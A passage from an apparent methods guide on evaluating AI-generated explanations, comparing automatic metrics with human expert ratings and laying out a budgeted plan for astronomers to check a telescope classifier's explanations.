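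The researchers compared this with simply giving a language model the instructions that the human judges had received. They tested both approaches with two language models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini, and measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau:

| Task | Judge, Qwen | AutoMetrics, Qwen | Judge, GPT | AutoMetrics, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
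| Chatbot answers | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Code completion | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though some differences are small. The exception is travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, where its score was unrelated to people's ratings. That dataset had only 37 examples for fitting. Even the best result, 0.38, means the score ordered about 69% of pairs correctly, assuming no ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

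None of these tasks involves explaining a model's decision, so the method still needs a test on explanations. In preliminary tests on travel plans and product descriptions, the newly written criteria did better than the existing metrics. This suggests that combining metrics may have failed for counterfactuals because the metrics didn't reflect what people care about, and that writing new criteria may help more than reweighting the existing metrics.

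Tuning a system to a fitted score can also work. Ryan and colleagues used one to improve an airline customer-service agent, whose success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%. Tuning the agent on actual success gave 68%. They could check the result because each task had a definite right outcome, but explanations usually don't have one. They also warn that a score built with one language model works less well when another model runs it, so the evaluator should refit and recheck the score after changing models. The score may also need rechecking as the explanations improve. *References Matter* (2025) notes that automatic metrics for text summaries tend to agree less with people as the summaries get better.

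### Reading the disagreements

A correlation shows how often a score and the experts disagree, but finding out why requires looking at individual cases. One practitioner interviewed for *ExCritique* said the most important issue was "making sense of the score". Another said their team usually reads a sample of outputs because there is no time to read them all, and found this unsatisfactory.

Hossain and colleagues built a tool that shows how three scores are distributed across explanations of answers about images. Users can open any case to see how each score arose. In a study with 16 researchers and practitioners, people flagged an average of 2.4 possible problems in ten minutes with the tool and 1.7 with a spreadsheet-style version. Nobody independently checked whether the problems were real.

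A single score can miss a flaw in an explanation. In one case, a model had to name the relationship between a cow and a sheep, and it answered "symbiotic" when the correct answer was "competitive". Its explanation scored a perfect 1.00 for covering the relevant concepts because it mentioned both animals. It scored only 0.48 for how clearly it supported the chosen answer over the alternatives, because the text supported both relationships.

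**Experts like an explanation, but it is unfaithful.** Usually the experts are judging whether the text is plausible, as they would with a well-written description of a streak near the detector's edge. Style can also influence their ratings. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that people who rated forecasters' written reasoning gave too much weight to its length. Collecting more ratings will not help, so the next test is to change the cited feature and, separately, features that the explanation leaves out, and see which changes affect the label.

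If experts do not understand a faithful explanation, it may be badly written, or the model's reasoning may be too complicated to follow. The evaluator can rewrite the explanation in plainer words, confirm that the new version is still faithful, and give each version to a different group of experts in a comprehension test. If experts understand the plainer version better, the wording was at fault. If both groups do badly, the reasoning may be too complicated, like the seven-clause rule for noughts and crosses that made people play worse. The team may then need a simpler model, or explanations that cover only part of its behaviour.

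If coverage is high but experts perform no better, the explanations may be catch-all sentences, or they may cover decisions that the experts already get right. The evaluator should recalculate coverage without the catch-alls and only for decisions where experts make mistakes. If coverage is still high, the evaluator can then compare real explanations with irrelevant ones, as in the second fraud study. If both have the same effect, the experts are probably ignoring the content or have no use for it.

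**Experts may give an explanation a low rating because they reject the model's answer.** A survey can separate the two judgements by asking about each. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) showed people who knew football a model's estimate of the chance that a shot would produce a goal, with a list of features that had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated their agreement with the estimate and the explanation separately. An evaluator can use such data to check whether explanations get low ratings mainly where experts reject the answer. If so, the next test is to have other experts rate the explanations with the answers hidden, as suggested for the astronomers' survey. The correct label, once known, will show whether the experts were right to reject the answer.

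The football study also tested the model's own confidence as a proxy for explanation quality. Confidence was no better than guessing at separating explanations that people rated highly from those they rated poorly. A program trained on the ratings ranked a good explanation above a poor one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A plan for 20 hours of expert time

Suppose six astronomers can each give three hours and 20 minutes, or 20 hours in total, to evaluating a program that explains the telescope classifier's labels. The developers want to use an automatic score for correctness to improve the program. The time could be divided like this:

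| Step | What the astronomers do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | All six rate a few explanations outside the sample and discuss their differences for 20 minutes | 2 |
| Check the score | They rate 60 explanations, with three ratings each, at two minutes per rating | 6 |
| Test the explanations in use | Each judges whether 40 labels are right, at one minute per label, with explanations for half of them | 4 |
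| Check again after tuning | They rate explanations of 30 new candidates, one from the original program and one from the tuned program for each candidate, with three ratings per explanation | 6 |
| Review | All six spend 20 minutes on the cases where the score and the ratings differ most | 2 |

The practice session can test the assumption that each rating takes two minutes. Participants in the counterfactual study took a median of 15 minutes for the whole session of 12 explanations, while experts who compared three long research reports for Hwang and colleagues took 45 to 50 minutes.

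A computer can calculate decision coverage for every class, look for catch-all sentences, and score every explanation for correctness. It can also test faithfulness on several hundred candidates by replacing the features an explanation cites and, for comparison, equally large patches it does not mention. None of this requires an astronomer, and the developers can repeat it for every version of the program.

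**What to sample.** The 60 explanations should include 15 from each of the four decision classes defined earlier. Sixty is enough to choose between a few existing scores, but too few to fit a new one with AutoMetrics. The test in use needs candidates whose true nature is known, and half of the 40 labels should be wrong. Each astronomer should see a given candidate only once, either with or without its explanation.

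The check after tuning uses new candidates. For each one, three astronomers rate the original program's explanation and the other three rate the tuned program's, without knowing which program wrote it. Each astronomer rates 30 explanations, half from each program. If the difference between the two programs' average ratings for each candidate has a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean difference across candidates will have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The check would then easily detect a fall of 1.4 points, the size found in the tutor study.

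The evaluator should report the correlation between the automatic score and the expert ratings, its 95% interval, and the ceiling set by the reliability of the ratings. If the correlation in the first check is 0.50, the interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.67. If the average ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the ceiling is √0.6 ≈ 0.77, and the correlation corrected for that reliability is about 0.65. The evaluator should also report the ratings for each decision class and the number of cases they are based on.

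The score can also help estimate the average rating of explanations that nobody has read. This is called prediction-powered evaluation, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) studies it for machine translation. Suppose the score, on a five-point scale, averages 4.2 for all explanations in one class. For the 15 that the astronomers rated, the score averages 4.1 and the astronomers' ratings average 3.6. The score is therefore 0.5 points too high on average, so the estimate for the whole class is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7.

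The amount of expert time this saves depends on the correlation r. If the evaluator adjusts the size of the correction to suit r, the same precision requires about 1 − r² times as many ratings. A correlation of 0.8 would save 64% of the ratings, 0.5 would save 25%, and 0.31, the trust score's correlation, would save less than 10%.

For the test in use, the evaluator should report results separately for right and wrong labels. The six astronomers will judge 60 wrong labels with explanations and 60 without, so if they catch about half of the errors, the difference will have a margin of error of at least 18 percentage points. A test of this size can reveal serious over-reliance, but not a small benefit. The plan also covers only two versions of one program, so the evaluator should not claim that the score can rank other programs.
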